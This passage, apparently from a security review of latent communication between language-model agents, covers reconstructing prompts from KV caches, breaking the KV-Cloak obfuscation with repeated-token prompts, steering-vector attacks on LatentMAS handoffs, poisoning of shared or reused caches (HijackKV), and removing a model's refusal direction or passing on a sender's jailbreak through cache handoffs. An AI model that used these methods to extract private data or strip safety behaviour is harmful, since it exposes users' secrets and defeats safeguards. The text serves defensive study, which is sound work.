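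The format of a message therefore affects how much an observer can recover from it. A full KV cache contains an entry for every position. In LatentMAS, each model adds to the message it passes on, so a first-layer lookup on the last handoff should recover the prompts of all the earlier models too. LatentMAS senders also reason in steps that they don't write out as text. These steps have no tokens to match, so an observer would need another way to read them.

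Interlat sends only the hidden states behind the sender's plan. These depend on a prompt that the observer doesn't have, which complicates a search for the matching text. However, they are the last-layer states from which the sender produced the words of the plan. An observer with the sender's weights could presumably produce those words the same way, at least before the adapter rescales the vectors. Interlat can also compress a message to as few as eight vectors, which should make it harder to read, though the compression is designed for speed rather than secrecy. Recovering the text behind a message is a narrower task than explaining what the message will make the receiver do.

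### When the observer lacks the exact weights

Luo and colleagues ran two tests in which the attacker's model had different weights from the target's. In the first, the attacker had the public Llama 3.1 8B model, and the target was a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. The tuned search scored 0.89 at the first layer, 0.26 at a middle layer and 0.76 at the last, so privately fine-tuning an open model leaves much of its cache readable. In the second, the attacker tried to read caches from LLaMA-2-7B using LLaMA-7B, and every score was below 0.1, no better than chance.

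Independently trained private weights therefore block this kind of direct matching. But they are a poor substitute for a key, because an operator can't replace them quickly after a leak and whoever hosts the model already has them.

An observer might also learn to translate one model's states into another's. Heo and colleagues fitted their mappers from only 500 texts that both models had processed. Someone who can submit text to a private model and read the resulting caches could collect similar pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) addresses the harder problem of translating between embedding spaces without paired data. It studies embeddings of whole texts, so it doesn't show that the same is possible for KV caches, but it is a reason not to rely on keeping a model's internal coordinates secret.

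### Encryption, and a cheaper scheme that failed

The usual defence against an observer is to encrypt the message in transit and in storage. According to Luo and colleagues, inference services usually encrypt the connection to the user but move and store caches unencrypted, because operators consider encryption too slow for so much data.

In their own measurement, AES, the standard symmetric cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, almost as long as the 3,439 that prefill took to compute it. At that rate, protecting a LatentMAS message of the size Liao and colleagues reported (144 to 296 MiB) would take roughly 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. But the test used serial PyTorch code without custom GPU routines, so it is weak evidence of how long an optimised implementation would take. An operator should time encryption on the actual system before ruling it out.

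Luo and colleagues propose a cheaper scheme called KV-Cloak. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. For one attention head, the keys in a block form a matrix K with one row per token, and the scheme replaces it with

K′ = S P (K + A) M.

S and M are secret invertible matrices that mix the rows and columns. P shuffles the rows in a new random order for every block. The shuffling does no harm because each key already contains its position. A is a secret mask with large entries, which the receiver uses to work out the shuffle without storing it. The scheme treats values in the same way. KV-Cloak reduced all of Luo and colleagues' attacks to chance level, left accuracy almost unchanged and took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte.

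Luo and colleagues based their security argument on the number of possible shuffles, which is 16!, or about 21 trillion, for a block of 16 tokens. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can get around nearly all of them with a prompt that repeats a single token. Every row of first-layer values in a block is then identical, so shuffling the rows changes nothing. Luo and colleagues had foreseen this problem and added the mask partly to solve it, but in their software the mask marks only one row, which can occupy just 16 positions. The attacker therefore sees only 16 different outputs, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices.

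An attacker can then use those matrices to recover other people's messages, because KV-Cloak reuses them across requests. On 3,000 real user prompts, with caches computed on GPUs, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in every block, but not the order within each block. On a subset of 602 prompts, they used a language model to restore the order, and the results were close in meaning to the originals (average cosine similarity 0.947). They could identify secrets from a list without knowing the order. In 100 synthetic cases, each with 100 candidate passwords, card numbers or similar values, they used the recovered tokens to identify the right one 97.5% of the time.

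The attacker must be able to read protected blocks and send a request that goes through the same secret matrices as the victim's. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real deployments meet the second condition. Changing the row-mixing secrets between requests stops the recovered matrices from working on other messages. Yi and colleagues also found the same weakness in the shuffling of two other open-source schemes. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

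Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption instead, which hides the content and detects changes to it. Their version, VeilKV, encrypts private parts of a cache while allowing requests to share a public opening. They checked that it works in vLLM, a widely used serving system. An established cipher with properly managed keys is a safer default than a new obfuscation scheme.

Adding random noise is even worse, because it ruins the receiver's answers before it stops the observer from recovering the text. Luo and colleagues added noise calibrated for differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one input can affect what an observer sees. Their limit was so loose (ε = 10⁸) that it guaranteed almost no privacy. Even so, the score of Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 0.708 to 0.026. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.457 to 0.258, while the tuned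 search still recovered the text almost perfectly at all three layers. The observer only has to tell the right token from the wrong ones, which takes much less precision than answering a question from the cache.

### LCGuard: removing what the receiver does not need

Encryption doesn't prevent the intended receiver of a message from learning more than it needs. For instance, a scheduling agent might need to know when a patient is free but not the patient's diagnosis. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a transformation that the sender applies to its cache before each handoff.

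The training sets two networks against each other. A decoder, with weights ψ, tries to reconstruct the sender's private input s from the transmitted messages M. The transformation, with weights φ, tries to prevent this while keeping the messages useful for producing the correct task output y. The objective is

min over φ, max over ψ: L_task − β L_rec,

where L_task = −log p(y | M) and L_rec = −log p(s | M), each averaged over the training examples. L_rec is high when the decoder gives the true secret a low probability. The weight β sets how much task performance to give up for secrecy. (The main equation in the paper has a plus sign before the second term, but the training algorithm uses the minus sign.)

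Asif and colleagues compared LCGuard with unprotected cache sharing on benchmarks that give agents private information. A reconstruction counted as successful if a judge model rated it as having the same meaning as the secret. The figures below are for chains of three or four models. Each arrow goes from the unprotected LatentMAS result to the LCGuard result.

| Model and benchmark | Secrets reconstructed | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
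|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, PrivacyLens | 87.1% → 21.6% | 72.0% → 71.0% | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, AgentLeak | 88.0% → 25.9% | 64.0% → 62.9% | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PrivacyLens | 88.5% → 20.5% | 74.0% → 72.5% | 0.81 → 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrivacyLens | 76.0% → 28.5% | 75.5% → 73.5% | 0.84 → 0.69 |

The reduction is large and accuracy falls only slightly, although helpfulness falls more. Noise did much worse. On Qwen3 4B and PrivacyLens, it left 33.2% of secrets recoverable and cut task accuracy to 42.0%. LCGuard also kept most of the speed advantage, running 3.6 times faster than text, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches.

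These results depend on how good the decoder is. In the reported training schedule, the decoder was updated once for each update of the transformation, so the transformation kept changing while the decoder adapted to it. A real attacker could wait until the transformation was final, then train a new decoder against it for as long as necessary. Asif and colleagues do not report such a test, but they did vary the decoder's size. The share of secrets reconstructed rose from 28.5% with the weakest decoder to 36.5% with the strongest. The published success rates are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could recover. Asif and colleagues state that LCGuard provides no formal privacy guarantee.

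The design of the transformation is another reason for caution. It leaves the original keys in place and adds a correction:

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(K)).

LN is a normalisation step and σ is a nonlinear function. W₁ compresses each key to a quarter of its dimensions, and W₂ expands the result. The correction can therefore change a key only within a subspace of that size, and the rest of the key is sent unaltered. An attacker who knew or learned that subspace could ignore it and compare the remaining three quarters of the key with the same part of candidate tokens' keys. Asif and colleagues tested only trained decoders, not this kind of search. They apply the transformation to the final layer's keys and values, so a system that sends every layer would have to protect the others too, especially the first.

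Some of the published numbers also need checking. With both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each of the five methods has the same attack success rate and helpfulness score on PrivacyLens as on AgentLeak, to three decimal places. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

### What the receiver can use, an observer can use too

An observer who has a complete cache can skip the search and load the cache into a copy of the receiver. Luo and colleagues did this and added an instruction to repeat the preceding content. The output was less exact than the search results, with an average BERTScore of 0.58, but it took only one pass of generation and revealed much of what the original text was about.

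More generally, if the receiver is a public model and uses no secret, anyone who holds the message can compute whatever the receiver computes from it, so no transformation can hide the information that the receiver needs for its task. Encryption avoids this problem because the receiver has a key that the observer lacks. If the receiver itself is untrusted, the sender's only protection is to leave out information that the task doesn't require.

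Success on the MAGPIE benchmark depends directly on private information. When LCGuard was tested on it with a chain of Llama 3B models, reconstruction fell from 78% to 29% and task accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. Raising β removes more information but eventually lowers task accuracy. In one series of tests, increasing β from 0 to 2 cut reconstruction from 81.0% to 19.5% and task accuracy from 75.0% to 61.0%.

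When an operator knows in advance which details the receiver should not have, the safest course is to remove them from the text before the sender processes it. Deleting their positions from the finished cache is less reliable, because later positions have already attended to them and may retain some of their content.

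## What happens when a latent message is altered or replaced

An attacker who can write to a latent message can change what the receiver does by adding the right vector to the message, without putting anything into words. Researchers developed the method for finding such vectors, activation steering, to study and control single models.

### Behaviour that lies along a direction

Steering changes an internal state z by the rule

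z ← z + αd,

where d is a direction with as many entries as z, and α sets the strength. The vector d is a steering vector. To estimate it, a researcher runs a model on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and subtracts the internal states of one from those of the other. The average difference is the simplest estimate.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in the model's hidden states that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. An attacker who can write to such a model's hidden states may therefore need only one vector to stop it from refusing.

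These vectors can also be transferred between models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) trained mappings between the internal states of different models and used them to transfer steering vectors, including some that affect refusal. They wanted to use small models to make larger ones safer, but an attacker could use the same technique to find a vector on one model and convert it for another.

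### An earlier case: messages between vehicles

Attacks on learned messages predate language-model agents. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied systems, such as self-driving vehicles, that share the intermediate features of their neural networks. A change too small to notice in one message could severely degrade the receiver's performance. The damage shrank as more honest participants contributed. Attacks prepared on a different model were harder to use against these messages than against ordinary inputs, because the attacker first had to match the victim's internal representation.

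One later defence, *Among Us* (2023), has a vehicle compare what it perceives alone with what it perceives when it adds messages from a random subset of its teammates. The vehicle can do this because it has its own sensors, but a language model that continues from a sender's cache often has no independent view of the text to compare against.

### Steering the handoffs in LatentMAS

Wang and colleagues applied steering to LatentMAS's chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, running on Qwen3-4B. They first attacked the system through text, instructing one of the first three models to defend a wrong answer as its own. On GSM8K, the wrong answer was always 0. Accuracy fell from 0.870 to between 0.213 and 0.350, depending on which model received the instruction.

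They then kept the problems that the system normally solved but failed under this attack, and subtracted the normal internal states from the attacked ones. They used these differences to estimate a direction, which they added to normal runs without the malicious text. Each test changed either the hidden states inside one model or the KV cache in one handoff.

They estimated the direction in three ways. The first was the average difference. The second, principal component analysis (PCA), subtracts the average and finds the line along which the remaining differences vary most. The third, RePS, uses gradients to train a vector that makes the attack's wrong answer more probable than the right one. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where the unattacked system scored 0.870.

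| What the attacker changes | Average difference | PCA | Learned (RePS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's hidden states | 0.903 | 0.693 | 0.292 |
| Critic's hidden states | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.257 |
| Refiner's hidden states | 0.912 | 0.873 | 0.195 |
| Planner → critic handoff | 0.611 | 0.434 | 0.133 |
| Critic → refiner handoff | 0.885 | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| Refiner → solver handoff | 0.372 | 0.496 | 0.195 |

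With PCA, changes to handoffs did far more damage than changes to hidden states, and Wang and colleagues conclude that handoffs are the more vulnerable part of a latent system. The learned vectors support this less clearly because they worked almost everywhere. On the HumanEval+ programming tasks, the learned vector lowered the score from a normal 0.604 to 0.031 when applied to the refiner's hidden states, but only to 0.463 when applied to its handoff to the solver. Protecting only the handoffs would therefore leave a serious gap if an attacker could also write to a model's memory while it runs.

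Some directions appear to have left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. The gains are probably not real, because the baseline and many of the attacked scores seem to come from different sets of problems. The baseline of 0.870 corresponds to 261 correct answers out of 300, while many attacked scores, including 0.912 and 0.434, fit a set of 113 problems. The smaller set may be easier, since random changes mostly left accuracy above 0.90 on what seems to be the same problems. If so, the published drops slightly understate the damage.

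The effect also depends on which part of the cache the attacker changes. Keys determine which positions the receiver attends to, and values supply what it takes from them. Averaged over the three handoffs, accuracy was 0.472 after PCA changes to both keys and values, 0.655 after changes to keys alone, and 0.879 after changes to values alone. The last figure is doubtful. For values in the critic's handoff at layer 13 and strength 6, one set of results gives an accuracy of 0.885, while another gives a drop that implies 0.292. Operators shouldn't assume that values are safe to leave unprotected.

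### Was it the direction, or just the disturbance?

Because any large enough change can break a model, Wang and colleagues tested whether the direction of the change mattered. They repeated the PCA attacks with random vectors of the same length, in the same place and at the same strength. Across 36 settings, average accuracy was 0.779 with the attack vectors and 0.906 with the random ones. For the planner's handoff, accuracy was 0.434 under the strongest attack and 0.879 with the random vectors.

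Random vectors sometimes did damage too. In one setting, accuracy with three random vectors averaged 0.605, with a standard deviation of 0.464, which implies that one of them cut accuracy below 0.1. But the attack vectors did more damage than the random average in 34 of the 36 settings. Wang and colleagues also derived directions from differences between ordinary runs, including between successful and failed ones. These left accuracy at about 0.93 in the planner's handoff.

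This is good evidence that the PCA directions carry something specific to the attack. The published controls don't cover the learned vectors, which produced the largest drops. PCA directions have length 1, but the RePS training objective doesn't limit the length of the learned vectors, so the same α can produce a much larger change with them. Some of their advantage may come from size alone.

A further check was meant to separate wrong answers from broken output. A setting counted as healthy on GSM8K and on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, if the scoring software could extract no answer from at most 2% of replies and at most 2% were degenerate. On HumanEval+, up to 55% of replies could lack an extractable program, because missing code blocks are common even in normal runs. Replies counted as degenerate if they were empty or contained long runs of underscores or one corrupted phrase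 from the prompt template, so fluent nonsense would pass the check.

This limitation matters for the most extreme result, a score of 0.000 on OpenBookQA with a learned vector in the planner's handoff. The test has 500 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 125 right. The chance of getting all 500 wrong this way is 0.75⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁶². A model that always gave the same letter would also score about 25% if the correct letters were evenly spread.

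Wang and colleagues don't explain the score, but two explanations are plausible. The training objective rewards wrong answers, so the system might have worked out the right option and avoided it every time. Alternatively, its replies might not have contained a valid option. The health check would miss this because it tests only whether the extracted prediction is empty, not whether it is A, B, C or D.

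Invalid replies seem more likely, since even the original attack in words left accuracy at 0.288 or higher. The learned vectors' scores of 0.050 and 0.074 in the other two handoffs could also reflect invalid replies. Until someone inspects the replies, these results are evidence that an attacker can make the system useless, but only weak evidence that the attacker can steer it precisely.

### How typical the strongest results are

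The main results also come from a search for the most damaging setting. Wang and colleagues tried every layer at strength 4, chose the most damaging one, then tried strengths from 1 to 8 and reported the lowest accuracy among the settings that passed the health check. For PCA changes to both keys and values on GSM8K, the lowest accuracy was 0.434, but the median over all valid settings was 0.810. For changes to hidden states, the lowest was 0.693 and the median was 0.894.

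Which number to use depends on the attacker. Someone with a copy of the system can run the same search offline, so the result from the strongest setting is a reasonable estimate of what they could do. Someone who can't test in advance would probably be much less successful.

Performance also drops abruptly as the changes get stronger. With PCA changes to the planner's handoff at layer 14, it fell by at most 3 percentage points at strengths 1 to 3, but by 22 points at strength 4 and 59 at strength 5. A system that tolerates small disturbances could therefore fail under slightly larger ones, and a test that stops at low strengths would miss this.

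A direction that an attacker finds on one set of inputs can also work on others. On 113 held-out GSM8K problems, PCA-based changes to handoffs kept 92% of their original effect. Some directions also transferred to different tasks. Adding a direction from GSM8K to the planner's handoff cut the OpenBookQA score from 0.910 to 0.416 and the HumanEval+ score from 0.604 to 0.128. Directions from HumanEval+ had much less effect, and none lowered the GSM8K score below 0.770.

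The attack also worked in other versions of the system. The most damaging PCA change cut GSM8K accuracy from 0.883 to 0.611 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.805 to 0.549 on Llama 3.1 8B. A test on Llama 3.2 3B shows little, because that system solved only 19% of problems without an attack. When the planner, critic and refiner each sent its message directly to the solver, accuracy fell from 0.813 to 0.389 at worst. When the messages were averaged token embeddings, like those CIPHER sends, a change to the planner's message cut accuracy from 0.956 to 0.664, but changes to the other two messages lowered accuracy by 7 points or less.

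It is less certain whether these vectors reproduce the errors of the original attack. In one problem, a person has 200 calories left and wants to eat crisps with 250 calories per 60-gram serving. The normal system answered 48 grams. Under both the written attack and the latent one, the system added a rule that only whole servings count and answered 0. However, this is a selected example. Of the problems that the system failed after a PCA change to the planner's handoff, it also failed 83% under the written attack, but chance alone would produce an overlap of 66%.

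### One dishonest specialist among several

In LatentMAS, each model builds on the message before it. The coordinator in Brito and Baquero's system receives messages from several specialists, so it still has honest evidence when one of them is compromised. They tested it on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the relevant facts among the participants. Without an attack, the Qwen3-4B coordinator gave the exact answer to 21 questions, a score of 0.323.

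The attacks on tensors changed only the cache entries for the compromised specialist's five unwritten reasoning steps. They did not alter the much larger part of the cache that holds the specialist's prompt and evidence.

| Change to one specialist | Access needed | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.323 |
| False but fluent claims | Text | 0.231 |
| Random replacement | Write | 0.000 |
| Multiplication by 8 | Write | 0.000 |
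| Reversed sign | Write | 0.354 |
| Random replacement of normal size | Write | 0.354 |
| Entries from another question, at normal size | Write | 0.338 |
| Optimised change of normal size | Write and gradients | 0.077 |

Random replacement and multiplication by 8 each made the coordinator lose all 21 correct answers. Reversing the sign made it lose two of them but gain others, and the apparent improvement in score to 0.354 is a difference of two questions. The random replacement was abnormally large, and it did no measurable harm once Brito and Baquero matched its size to that of honest entries.

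These results partly held on the larger model, Qwen3-8B. Multiplying the message by 8 again reduced the score to zero, but random replacement lowered it only from 0.415 to 0.200. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, random replacement lowered the smaller model's score from 0.448 to 0.000 and the larger model's from 0.523 to about 0.36. The larger model may be more resistant to random replacement, but two models from one family aren't enough to establish a trend.

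The specialist that writes fluent but deliberately false text poses a different kind of threat, because the model itself generates its cache. The coordinator chose the attacker's wrong answer on 27 of the 65 questions and lost 9 of its 21 correct answers. The overall drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.146).

Scores from such a small sample are noisy. The version of the system that used ordinary text scored 0.231 without an attack and 0.323 with a lying specialist, which is not good evidence that lying helps. In a further test on 16 questions, the malicious cache itself pushed the coordinator towards the attacker's answer on 10. Two colluding specialists did no more damage than one, again on 16 questions.

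The white-box attack is the most important result for anyone relying on detecting strange-looking messages. The attacker uses gradients through the coordinator to find a change that makes the right answer less probable while keeping the keys at their normal size. The attack cut exact match from 0.323 to 0.077 (from 21 correct answers to 5) and got past a filter that checked size. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the score fell from 0.470 to 0.160.

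The attack is also demanding, because the attacker has to run a separate optimisation for every question, and in these experiments each optimisation used the correct answer. When Brito and Baquero reused a change optimised for a neighbouring question, the score was 0.246, not clearly different from the unattacked score. A single change meant to work on all questions did no harm (0.354).

By contrast, the PCA directions in LatentMAS kept working on new problems. Several differences could explain this. In the chain, the attacked handoff carries everything the earlier models contributed, while the coordinator still receives honest caches from the other specialists. The LatentMAS attacker also had no limit on the size of the change beyond the strengths tested. Neither paper isolates these factors, so it is too early to conclude that an attacker without gradients is harmless, or that adding honest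 senders is enough protection.

### Why size is a poor guide to harm

The attention formula helps explain why similar-sized changes can have very different effects. If an attacker adds δ to a key k, the score q·k/√d that sets the position's weight changes by

q·δ/√d = ‖q‖‖δ‖ cos θ/√d,

where θ is the angle between the query and the change. Size limits how far the score can move, but the angle determines how far it does move. A change perpendicular to the query has no effect on that query at all.

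Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, derive an upper bound on the effect of a change, which grows in proportion to the sizes of the query and the change. Random changes usually have much less effect than this worst case. In an attention head with 128 dimensions, the cosine between a query and a random vector is typically about 1/√128, or 0.09, so a change that points along the query moves the query's attention score about 11 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. An attacker can use gradients to look for such directions across many heads and layers at once.

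Enough random damage can still reduce performance. Hossain and colleagues added noise to cached keys, deleted them or rotated them in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Gemma models, and report that performance fell by 15 to 30% on classification, question answering and summarisation. Rotation doesn't change a key's length, so a check on length alone would miss it.

Scaling does so much damage because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. Suppose one position has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 0. Its weight is e² (about 7) times that of any other position. Multiplying its key by 8 raises its score to 16 and its weight to e¹⁶ (nearly 9 million) times that of any other. Almost all of that head's output then comes from one position, whose value the attacker has also multiplied by 8.

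Reversing the key instead changes the score from 2 to −2, so the receiver mostly ignores the position. This does little harm if the receiver didn't need that position, as seems true in Brito and Baquero's system, where entries from another question did no harm either. But their attacks left the specialist's prompt and evidence intact, so the results don't show that an on-path attacker could reverse or swap a whole cache without doing damage.

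### Replacing a stored cache

An attacker who can write to stored caches could also replace all or part of one with another.

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) overwrote a continuous stretch of the active cache in Qwen3 models with one computed from a different topic, in 324 configurations. The conversation changed topic only when the replacement covered every layer. Even then, the change was sometimes delayed, and the model sometimes partly returned to the original topic. In LatentMAS, a change at a single layer could spoil a model's reasoning, so changing the topic seems to require a more complete replacement.

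### Poisoning a cache without write access

An attacker may not need to modify the stored numbers. Traditional systems reuse a cache only when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Some newer systems, including the commercial LMCache, also reuse the cache of a matching passage that appears after different text. This saves more computation, but a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the same words can have different caches.

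*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this difference in services that share caches between users. The attacker submits their own text followed by a common document, such as a company's FAQ. The service stores a cache for the document that also reflects the attacker's text. When another user submits the same document, the service reuses that cache, even though the new request doesn't contain the attacker's text.

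The attacker can't read or edit the store and needs only ordinary access to the service and a local model for optimising the text. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. They also report that the attack still works when only 10% of the passages come from the cache, when the system recomputes up to half of the reused entries, and after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. The attack can also transfer between models.

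Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, later measured lower success rates for HijackKV, between 2 and 68% on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They limited the attack to 32 optimised tokens and 200 optimisation steps, and tested it in a different kind of cache reuse. Their results therefore don't refute the original 94%, but they suggest that it depends on the attacker's resources and the target system.

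Their own attack needs only a chat interface. It targets systems that store the cache of an earlier answer and reuse it for similar questions, but discard the reasoning that led to the answer. The attacker gets the model to produce misleading reasoning followed by a normal-looking answer. The discarded reasoning still influences the keys and values cached for the answer.

When a later user asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded in 40 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. For related questions, where the system had to retrieve the poisoned cache itself, the rate was 16 to 46%. This rate was highest on MBPP, a set of programming tasks in which the related questions shared a goal. A text filter flagged only 1% of the stored answers.

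To separate the hidden influence from that of the visible text, Zhu and colleagues also computed a cache from the stored answer alone. The cache that reflected the discarded reasoning worked better than this one on every model and benchmark. However, the visible answer itself contained the attacker's chosen conclusion.

The success rates also don't measure a complete attack through the chat interface. Zhu and colleagues built the caches from prepared texts, then tested separately whether conversation could produce suitable ones, which it did in 94% of 90 trials, with at most 20 calls to the model. An attack that needs both steps would presumably succeed somewhat less often than the reported rates suggest.

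| Source | Access the attacker needs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Write access to cached keys | Performance 15–30% lower |
| *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* | Write access to every layer of a cache in use | Change of topic, sometimes delayed or partly reversed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary requests to a service with shared, position-independent caches, and a local model | 94% average success |
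| Zhu and colleagues | Chat access to a system that stores and shares the caches of past answers | 40–79% on the same question, 16–46% on related ones |

The two poisoning attacks are harder to stop with access controls, because the legitimate system computes and stores the harmful cache itself, so a signature on that cache would be valid. An operator can avoid the mismatch that HijackKV exploits by reusing a passage's cache only when all the preceding text is identical, though fewer requests can then reuse it. A system that discards its reasoning could recompute the cache from the text it keeps. This would remove the hidden influence of the reasoning, but not the influence of any false statement in the remaining text.

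## Injection through the sending model and the mapper

A handoff can make a receiver less safe even when nobody alters the message. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some also train them to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Much of this training takes effect while the model encodes its input. A receiver that continues from another model's cache encodes almost none of the input, so much of its own safety training may not take effect.

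Baser and colleagues tested this in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, published in November 2026. Most of their attackers wrote only text or chose which model computed the cache, and none edited a tensor. The results matter to any operator who has tested the receiving model's safety and assumes the whole system is as safe as that model.

### How a receiver can lose its safety training

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls refusal, which offers a way to observe the loss. Baser and colleagues measured how strongly this direction appeared in the receiver's state at the last token of a harmful prompt, on a scale where 0 is the receiver's average on harmless prompts and 1 is its average on a set of harmful ones. Their three receivers scored 0.71 or 0.72 when they read the requests themselves, but only 0.20 to 0.41 when they continued from the cache of a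 sender whose refusals had been removed. The receivers' weights were the same in both cases, so the drop must have come through the cache.

Independent evidence supports this. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped caches between chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and versions fine-tuned to show one of 12 behaviours. For habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, the original model usually took on the behaviour when it continued from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost it when it continued from the original's. Skills such as turning sentences into structured commands depended largely on the weights. A receiver could therefore take on a sender's willingness to comply while keeping its own abilities.

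In one case, harmful behaviour passed into an unmodified model. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when every cache entry came from the fine-tuned version, including the entries for the answer.

Two findings are more encouraging. For misalignment and similar behaviours, much of the effect depended on the last prompt token, which the receiver processes itself in Baser and colleagues' transfers. Loos and Eberle also found that more heavily fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache. Thoroughly trained refusals may therefore survive a handoff better than these light fine-tunes suggest, so ordinary safety-trained models need to be tested directly.

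### Three model families and four kinds of mapper

Baser and colleagues paired a smaller sender with a larger receiver in each of three model families: Qwen3 (14B to 32B), Llama 3 (3B to 8B) and Ministral 3 (8B to 14B). They used four kinds of mapper: Heo and colleagues' ridge regression, the nonlinear network from the same work, *CacheBridge* and SwaT. They fitted each mapper once on educational web text and once on chat conversations, for a total of 24 settings.

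In each setting, the experiments compared the receiver's replies after a handoff with its replies to the same requests in a native run. The main benchmark was 240 HarmBench requests, and the receivers complied with 18.8 to 30.0% of these in the native runs. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. A second model also judged all the replies and confirmed 782 of the 797 clearest differences. Nobody checked a sample of the replies after handoffs by hand, so an error common to both judges would remain in the results.

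A handoff also makes the receiver less capable. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 3.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and GSM8K scores fell by up to 46.0 points. The mappers that lowered accuracy most were not the ones that raised harmful compliance most, which is evidence against lost capability as the explanation for changes in what the receiver refuses. With no attack, the correlation between the loss in accuracy and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.40.

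Heo and colleagues' mapper kept only 41.6% of the receiver's accuracy on the Ministral pair, which could be another reason to doubt the Ministral results. Baser and colleagues traced the failure to how the mapper handled the rotation that encodes position. With the receiver's own rotation, the same type of mapper scored 68.4% on MMLU, compared with 72.2% when the receiver ran natively.

All the models have open weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the keys and values of each pair have matching dimensions. Newer designs often store something other than keys and values for every token. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that every model family except Meta's moved its newest model away from a plain per-token cache within one year. The exact rates from these experiments can't be assumed to hold for such models, but the underlying effect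 may. Qwen3.5-4B, one of Loos and Eberle's models, uses a fixed-size recurrent state in 24 of its 32 attention layers, and behaviours still moved with its cache.

### With no attacker, refusals shift in both directions

Baser and colleagues first sent plain harmful requests through unmodified senders and honest mappers. The receiver's rate of harmful compliance rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, it also significantly exceeded the sender's own rate, so the sender's tendency to comply does not fully explain the increase.

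Four of the eight Llama mappers made the receiver significantly safer, by up to 15.8 points. The receiver refused 4.8 to 7.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 6.8% natively, so it was not simply refusing everything. However, only two of these improvements held when the receiver sampled its replies instead of always choosing the most probable token. Those two mappers also cut the receiver's GSM8K score from 88.8% to 66.4% and 59.6%, so some of the apparent safety may reflect answers too poor to count as harmful.

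The calibration text also affected compliance. In most of the paired comparisons, calibrating on conversations, the obvious choice for a chat service, raised compliance more than calibrating on web text did, or lowered it less.

Refusals can also change when a model continues from a degraded copy of its own cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with caches stored at lower numerical precision. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues found that cache compression made some jailbreaks more successful and others less. Some attacks failed because they drew the model's attention away from their malicious request, which the compression then discarded. Ordinary quality tests are therefore a poor check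 on whether a model still refuses harmful requests, whether or not a second model is involved.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *To Cache or Not to Cache*, studied a case closer to a handoff, in which one variant of a base model directly reuses another variant's cache. *DroidSpeak*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, proposes this for fine-tuned variants because specialised models often process the same opening text. Lin and colleagues measured how safety changed when there was no attacker and proposed a repair called VReparo. Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues' study as evidence that cache reuse can remove intended safety behaviour. Baser and colleagues extend the question to models of different sizes and families, and to deliberate attacks.

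The same issue arises when an operator updates a model in the middle of a conversation. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports strong retrieval when updated GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1 models continue from their predecessors' caches. Retrieval tests check whether a model can find a fact in a long prompt, so they don't show whether it will refuse a request when it should. If the update was meant to improve safety, a conversation cached before the update might not get the full benefit.

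### What attackers gained from text, the sender and the weights

| What the attacker controls | Settings with a significant rise in harmful compliance | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 24 | 24.6 |
| A text request in a published jailbreak template | 21 of 24, for at least one of ten templates | 69.2 |
| A text request and when the system switches models | 16 of 24 | 38.8 |
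| The sending model | 24 of 24 | 45.4 |
| A text request, with knowledge of all the weights | 11 of 24 | 55.0 |

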